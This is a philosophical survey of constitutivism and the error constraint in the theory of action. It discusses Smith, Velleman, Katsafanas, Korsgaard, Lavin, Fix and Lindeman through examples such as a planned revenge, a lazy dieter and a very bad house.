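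Katsafanas calls the general difficulty the maximization problem and considers it severe. If acting commits a person only to meeting the standard to some degree, it does not yet commit her to acting well. The problem is closely related to Clark's second step, but Clark was asking how the aim could grade actions at all. Katsafanas has a scale for grading them, but he still has to explain why an agent should care about meeting the standard more fully.

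His own theory gives action two aims. One is what he calls agential activity, in which the agent approves of her action and would still approve if she knew all the motives that led to it. The other, which he takes from Nietzsche, is to meet and overcome resistance. He argues that drives motivate human action and that no particular object permanently satisfies a drive, so people who act on their drives keep looking for new difficulties. When he writes a chapter, for example, he aims partly at having something hard to do.

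### Smith's ideal agent

In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) reaches a similar result by starting from what the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson calls goodness-fixing kinds, rather than from an aim that every action has. The nature of a goodness-fixing kind settles what a good member of it is like. Toasters and burglars are such kinds, but pebbles are not, because no pebble is better than another at being a pebble. Smith thinks that agents are also such a kind. An agent is something that can act on its beliefs to get what it wants, so a good agent is very capable of knowing the world and of realising its desires in it.

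So far, this is no help to morality. A man who only wants to have fun, and has fun by torturing a baby, might be an excellent agent by this standard. David Hume would have said that such a man does not act against reason as long as his beliefs are sound and he chooses effective means. Smith tries to show that an ideal agent could not have just any desires.

His argument starts from a conflict between the two abilities. Suppose a man wants to believe that his business is sound. If he were perfect at realising his desires, he would believe it whether or not it was true, but if he were perfect at knowing the world, he would believe it only if it was true. He can't be both, so Smith concludes that Hume's picture of the ideal agent is incoherent as it stands. A defender of Hume could reply that the ideal agent has to live with some tension. But Smith thinks we should prefer a picture with less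 tension if we can find one. He finds one by giving the ideal agent a further desire that is stronger than the wish for comforting beliefs, namely a desire not to interfere with his own ability to know things.

According to Smith, the ideal agent would also want not to interfere with that ability in the future, and to make sure that he still had it. The same goes for his ability to realise his desires, so he would not act now to frustrate whatever he might want later. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary for the ideal agent to care about these abilities only in himself. This gives two requirements, not to interfere with other people's use of their rational abilities and to help make sure that they have such abilities to use. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis 2016) examines both.

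Ordinary people can be agents without having these desires. They only need to be able to act on their beliefs to get what they want, so they can fall far short of the ideal and still act. What an agent has reason to do depends on what the ideal version of that agent would want. Smith can therefore say that the torturer acts and that he has a reason not to torture.

Smith's argument depends most on its extension to other people, which is also its least secure step. As Davis reports, Smith points out that each of us relies on others not to interfere with our thinking, much as we rely on our own future selves. That is true, but my desire not to interfere with you protects your thinking, not mine. My own mind would be no less coherent without it, and coherence was the reason for adding such desires. So Smith has to rely on the charge that it is arbitrary to treat other people differently from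 oneself, and an egoist will answer that the difference is not arbitrary to him. Smith also argues that the reasons for protecting one's abilities would remain even if one changed so much in the course of using them that one became a different person. This poses some difficulty for the egoist, although he could reply that he cares only about whoever continues his own thoughts and plans.

Michael Bukoski has objected more generally that Smith's arguments about the ideal agent rely on premises he cannot defend, and that such an agent's desires would not give the rest of us reasons in any case. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* offers a limited defence of Smith on both points.

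### A planned revenge

Suppose Marta's colleague Henrik took credit for her best work and was promoted for it. She spends a year forging accounts that make him look like an embezzler, and he goes to prison. Marta knows that she is hurt and proud, and that she wants to see him suffer. She does not tell herself that she is serving justice or protecting the firm. Afterward, she has no regrets.

If action aimed at autonomy, as Velleman first proposed, Marta would have succeeded simply by acting. But she would also have succeeded if she had forgiven Henrik or bungled the forgery.

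The revenge is an excellent action by the standard of self-understanding. Marta knew what she was doing at every stage, and revenge is one of the most familiar explanations of human behaviour. She does better than someone who commits the same forgery while believing that she is protecting the firm. She might even have done worse by showing mercy, because if she had burned the forged accounts on the last night, on an impulse that made no sense to her, she would have understood herself less well.

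Velleman could accept some of this. According to Katsafanas, he thinks that the standards of action favour morality without requiring or guaranteeing it. They might favour it here, since Marta has to live among people to whom she can't explain herself, and if she also thinks of herself as a fair person, the revenge will be hard to fit into her story. But this depends on what else is true of her. If she has always thought of herself as someone who gets even, the revenge fits her story easily.

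Marta also achieves Katsafanas's two aims to a high degree. She approves of what she did, and since she already knows her motives, learning more about them is unlikely to change her mind. The plan also took a year and involved many obstacles, so it gave her more resistance to overcome than an anonymous letter would have. Katsafanas thinks the two aims together also give us grounds for rejecting some values. But neither aim concerns Henrik, so any objection on his behalf would have to come from some conflict within Marta's own values.

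Only Smith's version counts the revenge as a failure *because* of what it does to Henrik. Prison prevents him from doing most of what he wants. The forged accounts also interfere with other people, since the judge and jury are trying to find out what happened and Marta has made sure they get it wrong. An ideal Marta would have a desire not to do these things that overrode her desire for revenge. But this verdict depends on the step from oneself to others, and without it the ideal Marta would take good care of her own mind and go ahead with the forgery.

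All these versions except the discarded one allow Marta to act badly in some way. She could have misunderstood her motives, or carried out a plan that she would have disowned if she had known herself better. To count her *immorality* as a way of acting badly, a constitutivist has to include something about other people in the aim of action or the ideal of agency, and show that it belongs there.

### From an aim to an ought

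Even if a constitutivist could do that, Marta might ask why falling short as an agent should bother her. Silverstein argues that neither of the usual ways of understanding the purpose of action gives her an answer.

One way is to treat the purpose as a function, like that of a knife. A knife is for cutting even if it is too blunt to cut, so there can be defective knives. There could likewise be defective actions if action had a function in this sense, which Silverstein doubts. But it would not follow that anyone had a reason to do anything. A knife made of cotton is a terrible knife, but this alone does not give even a professional knife-maker a reason to use steel. He has a reason if somebody needs to cut something. Silverstein adds that arsenic is a very good poison and that sociopaths make excellent assassins, without recommending either. He also thinks his wife would be a terrible assassin,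 and does not mean this as a criticism. Calling Marta a defective agent might similarly be true without being a criticism of her.

The other way, which Velleman and Katsafanas prefer, is to treat the purpose as an aim. If I throw a ball of paper at the bin, I succeed when it goes in and fail when it lands on the floor. Silverstein objects that "success" only means getting what I aimed at. To conclude that I *ought* to get it in, or have a reason to, we need the further principle that people have reasons to pursue their aims. That principle is about what people ought to do, and constitutivists set out to explain such principles by the nature of action.

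Katsafanas thinks the principle is modest enough for nearly everyone to accept. He considers the worry that it would give a terrorist a reason to plant a bomb, and notes that some philosophers prefer a weaker principle, which requires a person either to take the means to an aim or to give up the aim. A terrorist can satisfy the weaker principle by giving up terrorism. Katsafanas thinks it would still require agents to pursue the aim of action, since nobody can give up acting.

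Marta could use the stronger principle in her own defence. If any aim gives a person reasons, her aim of ruining Henrik gives her a reason to forge the accounts. Katsafanas says that the aim of action is special only because nobody can escape it. On his view, this explains why everyone has the reasons that the aim gives, but not why they are reasons. He would therefore need a separate argument to show that these universal reasons outweigh Marta's reason to forge the accounts.

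Silverstein thinks that constitutivists can derive an ought from an aim by adding a theory of what reasons are. The aim of acting is also the aim of practical reasoning, the thinking that leads to action. If reasons for action just are the considerations that figure in successful practical reasoning, then the aim settles what our reasons are without any further principle. He admits that this is controversial, since one can always ask whether a consideration of that kind really is a reason. The theory would also leave the content of the aim unchanged, so if Velleman is right that we aim at self-understanding, Marta's reasons might well support her revenge.

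Singh, in *What's in an Aim?*, doubts that an aim could have authority over us merely because every agent has it. That would explain why the standard applies to all agents rather than only some, but not why it has authority over any of them. Singh also questions the comparison with belief, and reports that Velleman no longer thinks belief aims at truth in the way that action has an aim. Nishi Shah persuaded him with a dilemma. When people deliberate about what to believe, they consider only evidence of what is true. If a tendency to seek the truth is strong enough to explain this, it should also prevent wishful thinking, which does happen. If the tendency is weak enough to allow wishful thinking, it can't explain why only evidence counts in deliberation.

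Singh would replace aims with commitments. On this view, to believe something is to commit oneself to its truth, and the commitment creates the standard, much as a promise creates an obligation. This easily explains wishful thinking, because people don't always live up to their commitments. It may also explain the standard's authority, if people can bind themselves by an act of will in the way Singh supposes. Singh thinks that when agents act, they commit themselves to their actions being intelligible to themselves and others, but does not work out which standards follow. Marta's revenge is perfectly intelligible to her and to anyone who knows what Henrik did.

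## The error constraint: what makes a principle breakable

Velleman, Katsafanas and Smith try to leave room for failure in action, as Korsgaard does. The obvious reason is that people do act badly. But many philosophers think a theory of action would have to leave this room even if everyone behaved perfectly, because they accept the error constraint, the claim that a principle governs an agent only if it is in some sense breakable. Fix, in *The Error Condition*, illustrates the idea by comparing the law of gravity with traffic law. If fruit fell faster than some formulation of the law of gravity allowed, physicists would have to correct the formulation. But if a driver keeps to the left on Route 66, the driver has broken American traffic law, and our statement of that law can still be correct. If nobody could break the standards of action, they would be more like the law of gravity than like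 traffic law, and it would be odd to tell people that they *ought* to follow them.

Critics use the constraint against Korsgaard, but she accepts it herself, and she used it in the 1990s to attack a rival view.

### Korsgaard against the instrumentalist

The rival view is instrumentalism, which Fehige, in *Instrumentalism*, defines as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. An instrumentalist accepts only the hypothetical imperative, the principle that we should take the means to our ends, which almost everyone accepts. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that this position is unstable because someone who accepts only this principle cannot explain how it guides anybody.

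The man in the earlier example makes health his end but spends the year on the sofa. The instrumentalist wants to call him irrational, but first has to explain what makes health his end. If a person's ends are whatever he goes on to pursue, the man's end was comfort rather than health, and he took effective means to it. The same would be true of anyone else who seemed to neglect an end, so nobody could knowingly fail to take the means to his ends, and the hypothetical imperative would be impossible to break.

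The instrumentalist might say instead that a person's ends are what he really wants, and that people reliably take the means to those ends once they know the means. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, replies that this allows for mistakes but not for irrationality. A woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar she thinks is vodka has made a mistake, but her will is not defective, because the drink makes sense given what she believes. If all apparent failures to take the means are like this, the hypothetical imperative only describes how beliefs about means affect people.

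Korsgaard thinks that such a description cannot support the word "ought". If the principle is only a description, telling someone that he ought to see a dentist amounts to predicting that he would go if he understood what the visit would do for him. We use "ought" in the same way when we say that a colleague who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. And if being predictable were enough to make a principle rational, too many principles would count as rational. Even if we could reliably predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticised, nobody would conclude that reason requires them to do so.

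Korsgaard also thinks that the instrumentalist misdescribes what happens when people give in to temptation. An addict may tell himself that taking heroin just this once will do him no harm. The instrumentalist says that the addiction has clouded his judgement and that he then acts sensibly on a false belief. Korsgaard suspects that, usually, the addiction weakens his control over what he does, and he produces the belief to hide this from himself. People do the same in much less serious cases, as when they deny having dozed off or, when asked, invent a reason for something odd they did because of a hypnotist's suggestion. If she is right about the addict, he uses the false belief to excuse breaking a principle that he accepts.

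Korsgaard argued in 1997 that the hypothetical imperative cannot stand alone, and that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless there are also ends we are required to have. If she is right, one cannot accept the hypothetical imperative and remain neutral about ends.

### What the instrumentalist can say

The instrumentalist's best reply is to give a better account of what ends are. As Fehige notes, the merit of instrumentalism depends on what we mean by a person's ends, which could be something other than what he pursues or most wants. An end could be something he has decided on. The man on the sofa decided in January to get fit. He bought running shoes, told his sister, and turned down a holiday that would have interrupted his training. In June he still regards the matter as settled and winces when his sister asks about it. He has an end, he knows the means, and he is not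 taking them, so he is breaking the hypothetical imperative by his own standards.

This reply does not require health to be a good end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates whether a person ought to have an attitude from whether it coheres with his other attitudes. A thief who has decided to rob a bank but can't be bothered to find out when it opens is incoherent, whether or not he ought to rob it. He could become coherent either by finding out or by giving up the robbery.

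So an instrumentalist can satisfy the error constraint, provided that she does not define ends by what people pursue. Korsgaard could still fairly ask why the man on the sofa should care about a decision he made in January, now that he would rather lie down. But that question concerns the authority of the hypothetical imperative, and the man is still a counterexample to her charge that nobody could break it.

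Another, less accommodating defense of desire-based theories gives up the instrumental norm altogether. *Against All Reason?* argues that any such norm would have to pass two tests, "reasonable expectation" and "possible violation", and that every interpretation, including Korsgaard's, fails one or the other. On this view, the man on the sofa may have reasons to exercise because of what he desires, but he does not break a separate rule about means and ends. A desire-based theorist who accepts this can therefore grant that the rule is unbreakable without giving up the theory.

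Korsgaard's own theory also has to satisfy the constraint, which is one reason she thinks people can determine their own actions partially and badly. In a note, she compares this to speaking English. A learner who says "she go home yesterday" has broken a rule of English, because she is recognisably trying to speak it and the rules generally guide her efforts. If imperfect English didn't count as English at all, the rules of grammar would stop applying to people as soon as they broke them.

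### Lavin's three readings

So far the phrase "can be broken" has gone unexamined. It could mean that the principle rules something out, or that the particular person it applies to is able to do what it rules out. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, separates these, and distinguishes two versions of the second. Fix quotes his definitions, which come to this:

- Logical reading: a principle governs an agent only if there is some kind of action that would violate it, if she did it.
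- Weak imperatival reading: there must be such a kind of action, and she must be able to do it, no matter why she would.
- Strong imperatival reading: there must be such a kind of action, she must be able to do it, and her doing it must be a genuinely practical error.

A practical error is one that does not come from a defect in an agent's theoretical reasoning (her reasoning about what is true). The man on the sofa makes a practical error, while the woman with the vinegar makes a theoretical one.

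The strong reading entails the weak one, which entails the logical one. If a person can break a principle through a practical error, she can break it, and if she can break it, something would count as breaking it. The converses do not hold. Suppose Ida always does what she judges best but sometimes misreads labels. She can fail to take the means to her ends, but only by mistake, so in her case the hypothetical imperative passes the weak test and fails the strong one. Suppose Otto also always does what he judges best, but never misreads anything. In his case the hypothetical imperative passes only the logical test, because some things would violate it but he cannot do them. A principle like "either exercise or don't" fails even the logical test, since nothing anyone did would violate it.

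Korsgaard needs the strong reading against the instrumentalist who says that people always take what they believe to be the means to what they really want, because that instrumentalist already allows for mistakes. But if someone defines a person's ends as whatever that person pursues, nobody can knowingly neglect the means to their ends. A principle against doing so fails on the logical reading too, so this part of her argument would hold even if both imperatival readings were wrong.

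The crudest form of constitutivism holds that whatever breaks a constitutive standard is not an action. If that were right, no kind of action would violate the standards of action, so they too would fail the least demanding version of the constraint. A constitutivist who adopts the logical reading therefore still has to explain how an action can be defective, but she no longer has to show that every agent is capable of defective action.

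### Lavin's two arguments

Lavin rejects both imperatival readings, but he is not hostile to constitutivism. His first argument relies on it, and in *Forms of Rational Agency* (2017) he looks for a version that drops several assumptions its best-known defenders share. In the 2004 article, he considers what constitutivism implies about the ability to act.

Constitutivists hold that anyone who acts is committed to certain principles, because the capacity to act is partly the capacity to follow them. If an imperatival reading is true, every agent must also have the capacity to violate those principles, and it seems that this capacity must also be part of what it is to be an agent. But if agency consists equally in following a principle and in violating it, we can no longer explain why an agent is committed to following it rather than breaking it. Lavin thinks the idea of a power to resist reason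 is confused, like treating blindness as a capacity not to see.

Fix develops the argument by supposing that complying with a principle and deviating from it are two different things that agents do. Either agents have a separate capacity for each, or they have one capacity that includes both.

If an agent has two capacities, one for complying with a principle and one for deviating from it, she must settle which to use. Any instruction to use one of them is a further principle, which she can also comply with or deviate from. However many instructions we add, they amount to "comply or deviate". Nobody can fail to do that, so it violates the error constraint. If there is only one capacity, exercising it properly means both complying and deviating, which is impossible, so it violates the more familiar condition that "ought" implies "can". Either way, no principles of action are left.

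Lavin's other argument is about perfectly rational agents. He means an earthly agent rather than God, one who might have turned out differently but now acts only correctly, and does so by more than luck. An example would be a bookkeeper who has become so honest over the years that no temptation would lead her to falsify an account. According to Lavin, if she would go wrong in some situation but happened never to be in it, her good record would be an accident. So if she is perfect, error must be impossible for her. But then both imperatival readings imply that the principles of practical reason no longer govern her, and that she is no longer required to be honest because she has become completely honest.

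Korsgaard accepts part of this. In a 1997 footnote that Fix quotes, she says that we can conceive of a perfectly rational will as guided by reason only if we also conceive of it as capable of resisting reason. Lavin thinks this gets perfection wrong. In his view, we can respect the intuition behind the error constraint by saying that every kind of practical thought has its own characteristic defect. Honesty, for example, would make little sense as a standard if dishonesty were not a way for people to go wrong. Lavin does not make the further claim that each person must be able to go wrong in that way.

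Bradford Cokelet replied to Lavin in *Ideal Agency and the Possibility of Error* (2008). Fix cites this as the only previous reply and offers his own, which tries to keep what is right in both Lavin and Korsgaard.

### Adding, walking and tripping

Fix agrees that complying and deviating can't be two abilities on the same level. But he disagrees about which readings of the constraint this rules out, and his reasons depend on his view of what a capacity is.

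Fix reserves the word "capacity" for potentialities for activity, such as walking, which a person can do well or badly. A person can also explode, but that is only something she is vulnerable to, and it can't be done well or badly. Fix argues that the nature of a capacity sets the standard for its exercise. For example, 54 is the right answer if someone is adding 36 and 18, but the wrong one if she is dividing 36 by 18, where the right answer is 2. Whether the figure she writes is an error depends on which capacity she is exercising.

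Unlike the comparison with houses, this explains why a movement is subject to a standard it fails to meet. The person who writes 2 has broken the rules of addition *because* she was adding. She can count as adding without getting the sum right, and the rules still apply to her when she gets it wrong.

Constitutivists want standards that apply to every action, not only to adding. Fix compares the general capacity to act with the capacity to speak. Just as nobody can speak without speaking some language, nobody can act without doing some particular thing, such as walking or adding. What is true of acting in general is also true of each way of acting. Fix thinks that acting includes taking sufficient means to one's end, so this is a standard for everything people do. He also thinks that some apparent ways of acting are not real possibilities. A person can strut or saunter forward but cannot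 walk forward backward, and nobody can have the capacity to sail to the edge of the earth, because there are no means to that end.

Anyone who can walk can also trip, whereas goldfish and rocks can't, so the possibility of tripping comes with the capacity to walk. But it would be strange to call tripping a second capacity that walkers have. We explain tripping by what it interferes with. Burping doesn't interfere with walking, so it isn't a defect in a walk, though it is a defect in a song. Fix concludes that walking is something a person can *do* because she has the capacity, whereas tripping is something that can *happen* when she exercises it.

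Fix finds the same idea in Kant, who says that freedom is really an ability to follow the law reason gives, and that the possibility of deviating from this law is an inability. Gilbert Ryle made the same point about spelling when he said that a person who can spell can also misspell, but in a different sense of "can", because misspelling is "not another competence but a liability". Fix thinks Korsgaard should agree. Her own examples of irrationality in 1997 are people paralysed by terror or made inert by depression, and something has happened to these people.

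This answers Lavin's first argument. If the capacity to follow a principle carries with it a liability to deviate, then agency does not consist equally in following the principle and in violating it, and it remains clear which of the two an agent is committed to.

Fix can therefore accept a version of the strong imperatival reading. On his version, a principle governs what a person does only if she is liable to basic practical errors in following it, where an error is something that *happens* when she acts. A basic practical error does not come from the faulty exercise of some other capacity, as an error caused by misjudging the terrain before a walk would. In an example Fix borrows from J. L. Austin, a sergeant orders a right turn and a soldier turns left by mistake, even though he was paying attention and knows his right from his left.

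### Does Lavin's own reading survive?

Fix thinks Lavin's criticism also refutes the logical reading, which Lavin meant to keep. The logical reading still refers to a kind of action that would violate the principle. Fix takes this to imply that another agent could perform such an action, even if I could not. If it is confused to treat deviation as something I do, it is equally confused to treat it as something another possible agent does.

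Lavin probably does not have to accept this. His definition requires only that an action of a certain kind *would* violate the principle, not that anyone has a special capacity to violate it. The driver on Route 66 exercises her capacity to drive, and by driving on the left she breaks the law. The soldier exercises his capacity to turn left. Neither needs a further capacity to disobey.

But the same point helps the imperatival readings, which require the agent to be able to do something that would violate the principle. The driver can do this by driving on the left. Lavin's first argument works against anyone who believes in a power to break principles as such, but the imperatival readings do not obviously need such a power, so his argument about perfect agents is the more serious obstacle to them.

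### A perfect agent with bad luck

Fix answers that argument by denying that a perfect agent is immune to error. He distinguishes errors that reveal a defect in the agent's abilities from errors that come from outside. Suppose someone is as good at building sandcastles as a human can be. She builds further up the beach than the sea has ever reached, but an undiscovered underwater volcano erupts and an enormous wave washes the castle away. She has failed, though not through any lack of skill. Fix says that perfection rules out only errors that come from a defect in the agent's abilities.

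Lavin's worry was that if some circumstance would have made the agent fail, her success must be an accident. Fix thinks Lavin confuses accidental success with success that depends on the world. People can breathe only where there is oxygen, but we don't think it is an accident when a healthy person breathes. Human action likewise depends on the ground staying firm and other people not interfering, and this dependence is part of what it is for a limited creature to act. When a perfect agent succeeds, her skill explains her success even though a volcano could have prevented it.

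This is convincing about success, but it less clearly saves the error constraint, which was supposed to be about *breaking* a principle. The sandcastle builder chose her means as well as anyone could. She seems to be in the same position as the woman who mistook vinegar for vodka, or a better one, since she didn't even misread a label, and Korsgaard would say that neither is irrational. Korsgaard required that an agent be able to go wrong by her own lights, but a perfect agent cannot do so if she can go wrong only by being thwarted.

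The difficulty is greater for moral principles. A wave can stop someone from achieving her end, so bad luck at least looks like a way of falling short of the hypothetical imperative. But no wave can make the honest bookkeeper adopt a dishonest maxim. An accident might put a false figure in her accounts, but she would not have lied. So if Fix wants to say that the categorical imperative governs her, and that an agent must be able to break any principle that governs her, he cannot use external accidents to explain how the bookkeeper could break this one. Lavin's suggestion that dishonesty need only be a possible defect of *people* explains her case more easily.

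### Breaking a principle on purpose

Fix's account suits his examples, which are mostly slips, and it also suits weakness. The man on the sofa has the capacity to carry out his decisions, and laziness interferes with it much as a loose paving stone interferes with a walk. But much bad action is deliberate. The woman who makes a false promise to get a loan says the words she intends to say, and they have the effect she intended. It is hard to see what happened to her in the way that tripping happens to a walker.

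Fix knows that such cases encourage people to think of deviance as an activity. The most famous is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who declares "Evil, be thou my good" and seems to oppose goodness rather than merely fall short of it. Fix rejects this reading in a note, pointing out that in the surrounding lines Satan is in despair because he has fallen from grace and can never be reconciled with God. Fix reads the declaration as Satan's resignation to his own corruption, not as the clear-eyed conviction of an enemy.

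Milton's Satan may be in despair, but the woman who wants the loan need not be, and an account of action should be able to describe her without assuming that she is.

Fix comes closer to the problem of defective action in two other notes. In one, he says that a full account of error would distinguish a doctor who kills a patient through lack of skill from one who kills through the malicious use of skill. The first has not fully developed her capacity, and the second has a perverted form of it. In the other, he says that how a constitutivist should understand intentional deviation is an important question but irrelevant to the error constraint. A virtuous person would not deviate intentionally but can still make errors in acting, so the constraint must rest on something more basic than intentional wrongdoing.

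This is a fair point about the constraint. Fix only has to show that the standards of action are breakable, and one soldier turning the wrong way is enough for that. But to solve the problem of bad action, we still need to explain how a false promise, one of the cases that first made people doubt constitutivism, can be both an action and a violation of the standards for action.

One could try to extend his account with another remark of Ryle's that he quotes. When a clumsy man trips, he fails, but when a clown trips in the same way as a joke, he shows his skill. What counts as a defect therefore depends on which capacity we have in mind. The malicious doctor's injection is skilful poisoning but terrible medicine. Similarly, the false promise could be good lying but bad acting, and the woman would have lied on purpose without having any special capacity to act badly.

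But this extension conflicts with Fix's claim that the principle of acting restricts the particular ways of acting, so that nobody can have a capacity whose exercise goes against it. That is why there is no such thing as walking forward backward. If honesty were part of the principle of acting, lying would go against it too, and there could be no capacity to lie. Yet lying meets Fix's own test for a capacity, which is whether a creature can develop or exercise it well or badly, since people learn to lie and some become very good at it.

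A constitutivist could respond that only efficacy, not honesty, is part of the principle of acting. Then lying is an ordinary capacity, but the liar has not broken any standard of action, and the account no longer explains what is wrong with her. Alternatively, the constitutivist could say that the liar has developed innocent capacities, such as speaking and predicting what others will believe, and that lying is a perverted use of them. This looks more promising for a constitutivist who wants to include morality, but he would have to explain what makes lying a perverted use of the capacity to act when it serves the liar's ends perfectly well. This is even harder to explain in the case of someone like the swindler, who lies wholeheartedly for years.

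### Blame and resentment

Lavin and Fix argue about what the error constraint requires but say little about why we should accept it. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a University of Michigan dissertation, addresses that question for ethics.

One familiar argument for the constraint draws on Wittgenstein's suggestion, in his remarks on following rules, that if whatever seems right to me is right, it makes no sense to talk about being right. Another appeals to alternate possibilities, and says that a person deserves credit or blame only if she could have done otherwise. The dissertation rejects both. There are also independent reasons to be wary of them. Wittgenstein's remark shows at most that seeming right must differ from being right, which is closer to Lavin's logical reading than to the claim that each of us can go wrong. And many philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt,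 think a person can be responsible for what she does even if she could not have done otherwise.

The dissertation appeals instead to what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, which are our responses to the good or ill will people show one another. If a lender discovers that the woman never meant to repay him, he resents her, but he would feel differently if a bank error had stopped the payment. A morality that nobody could fail to live up to would give us nothing to resent in anyone. It would have no place in this part of human life, which seems a good reason to doubt that it would be a morality.

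Grounding the constraint this way changes which failures matter. The lender resents deliberate failure, which Fix sets aside. He does not resent people for tripping, and he wouldn't resent the woman if she had said "Tuesday" when she meant "Thursday". So a constitutivist who showed only that slips are possible would satisfy the constraint as Fix understands it, but would not make room for resentment.

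Basing the error constraint on resentment may also help with Lavin's bookkeeper. Nobody resents her, since she has done nothing wrong, and our practice of resenting dishonest people does not seem to depend on her being capable of dishonesty. On this basis, it is natural to require that people in general be able to fail morally, but harder to see why each person must be able to.

The dissertation covers only ethics in detail, but it suggests that a similar justification could extend to practical reason, epistemology and the philosophy of language. Extending it to practical reason is not straightforward, because hardly anyone resents the man on the sofa for neglecting his own health. The attitudes that support the constraint for morality therefore do not directly support Korsgaard's original use of it against the instrumentalist.

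The dissertation also argues that the constraint reveals a hidden weakness in Korsgaard's attempt to ground morality in agency. She answers the general charge that her principles are unbreakable by saying that a person can determine herself partially and badly, as a learner can speak bad English. But that answer is hard to reconcile with the lender's resentment. He holds the false promise against the woman as something she did to him, and it would be strange to tell him that she had only partly done it.

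## Kinds without a minimum standard, and morality as a practice

The lender could say that the woman fully wronged him if an action could violate a moral standard without being any less of an action. Two proposals would allow this. Lindeman's is about how things of any kind relate to their standards, and Pauer-Studer's is about morality as a practice.

### A minimum amount of goodness

Lindeman calls constitutivists naive if they think that a thing belongs to a kind because it satisfies the kind's standards. Hardly anyone holds this view. Most constitutivists accept the threshold commitment, which is the view that a thing can meet the standards to varying degrees but must meet them to some minimal degree to belong to the kind. Unlike naive constitutivism, this view allows for bad actions and bad houses.

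Lindeman objects to the idea that a thing needs a minimum amount of *goodness* to belong to its kind, so that the features that make it a good member also make it a member at all. She accepts other minimum conditions, such as that a lake has to be bigger than a puddle. Korsgaard says that we can criticise an out-of-date encyclopedia by calling it a poor one, or by saying that it isn't an encyclopedia, just a compendium of nineteenth-century opinion. Luca Ferrero once told Lindeman that some coffee was so bad that it wasn't even coffee, and years later he still insists that he meant this literally. Lindeman maintains that it was coffee, though very bad.

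Constitutivists have a reason to accept the threshold commitment. Korsgaard's answer to the careless builder relies partly on the risk of ending up with no house at all, and Katsafanas's cut-off has a similar role. Lindeman argues that the commitment's disadvantages outweigh its benefits.

### Bad spouses

The first problem concerns kinds that have standards but no minimum standard. There are better and worse spouses, and a bad spouse can improve. But people become spouses through a legally recognised event, not by being good at it, and they stop being spouses when they divorce or one of them dies. Cruelty and desertion may be grounds for divorce, but they do not themselves end the marriage. Annulment is no exception, because it establishes that there was never a marriage.

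Lindeman points out that when American law changed to let same-sex couples marry, we took it to have allowed them to *become* spouses. We did not think they had already been spouses because they behaved as good spouses do. And a man thinking about why he should treat his wife better would never consider that he might otherwise be automatically divorced.

Threshold constitutivists could reply that their theory doesn't cover spouses. Lindeman thinks this would be a loss, because constitutivism was supposed to provide a single explanation of the standards for hearts, houses, beliefs and actions. Someone who only wants a theory of action may not mind. But the example shows that a kind can have defective members without having a minimum standard, so the threshold commitment is not the only way to allow for bad action.

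### The Very Bad House

Houses seem to fit the threshold commitment much better. Korsgaard takes the eventual collapse of her cracked house to show that a house that becomes bad enough is no longer a house.

Lindeman tests the threshold commitment with an abandoned house that only just meets the supposed minimum for being a house. It then gets slightly worse and falls below that minimum, but at that moment a witch casts a spell, and a strong wind blows in just the way needed to keep the walls up. In an alternative version, a very quick builder uses scaffolding instead. The building has not collapsed, but the threshold commitment implies that it is no longer a house.

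To avoid this result, a defender would have to find some good feature that the wind preserves. Lindeman considers three:

- **Standing.** If a thing has to be standing to be a house, then no house can fail to stand. Violability then rules out standing as one of the standards for houses.
- **Stability.** If everything that is in fact standing counts as stable, then every house is stable and the same difficulty arises. If a stable house is one that would stay up in a wide range of conditions, then houses can lack stability, but this house does lack it, because it would fall if the wind dropped.
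- **The ability to shelter.** If every standing house has this ability, it can't be a standard for houses. If some standing houses lack it, this one may well be among them.

Lindeman concludes that Korsgaard has mistaken a cause of ceasing to exist for a way of ceasing to exist. Cracks can cause a house to collapse, which destroys it, but being badly cracked is not itself a way of ceasing to exist.

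Korsgaard could accept that the building is no longer a house. People call a building with gaping walls a ruin even while it stands, and houses are for shelter, not for staying up. This reply is reasonable, and Lindeman allows that some account of houses might make the result easier to accept. But Korsgaard could then no longer rely on our sense that a house stops existing when it falls down.

The example creates more trouble for Korsgaard's account of agents. Her oligarch, who lives by prudence, would lose control of himself if he met a strong enough temptation. Suppose he never meets one, so that luck holds him together as the wind holds up the house. If Korsgaard's criticism is that he is *liable* to fall apart, she has identified something that might one day stop him from acting, but until then his actions may be as complete as anyone's. To show that they are less complete, she would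 have to find something already missing from them.

### Standards that stop applying

The third difficulty, which Lindeman calls normative anemia, concerns the standards themselves. Suppose a building has to be waterproof to some degree to be a house, and one more leak would take it below the minimum. When the leak appears, the building stops being a house rather than becoming a worse one. The standards for houses would therefore stop applying to it exactly when it violated them most seriously.

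Lindeman adds that the risk of ceasing to exist cannot explain why standards apply to things in general, since they also apply to houses, which don't care whether they exist.

A defender might answer that we can still criticise the builder, who set out to make a house and failed. That seems enough for houses, but Korsgaard thinks agents build themselves. A person who fails once has usually acted many times before, so there is still somebody to criticise. But the further she falls below the minimum, the less of an agent there is to hold responsible, whereas we normally expect a person to have more to answer for as her conduct gets worse.

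### What a thing is for

Lindeman does not think constitutivists can avoid these problems by defining action by its aim. As she reads it, the aim Velleman assigns to action already brings in a minimum standard. Also, the simplest way to have an aim is to intend something, and only agents can intend things, so intending can't be what makes someone an agent in the first place.

Ralph Wedgwood's account of belief avoids both difficulties. He says belief is the attitude that is correct only when what one believes is true. But Lindeman notes that Wedgwood uses the standard to explain what belief is. Constitutivists wanted to derive the standard from an account of what belief is.

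Lindeman also doesn't think that a thing must be performing its function to belong to a kind. Korsgaard sometimes writes as if it must. She says, for example, that the machine we call a vacuum cleaner is only a heap, and that using it makes *you* into a vacuum cleaner. Lindeman replies that she herself is not a vacuum cleaner, since nobody can assess her by the standards for vacuum cleaners. Similarly, a strip of aluminium siding is bad for sawing down a sapling, but it isn't a defective saw.

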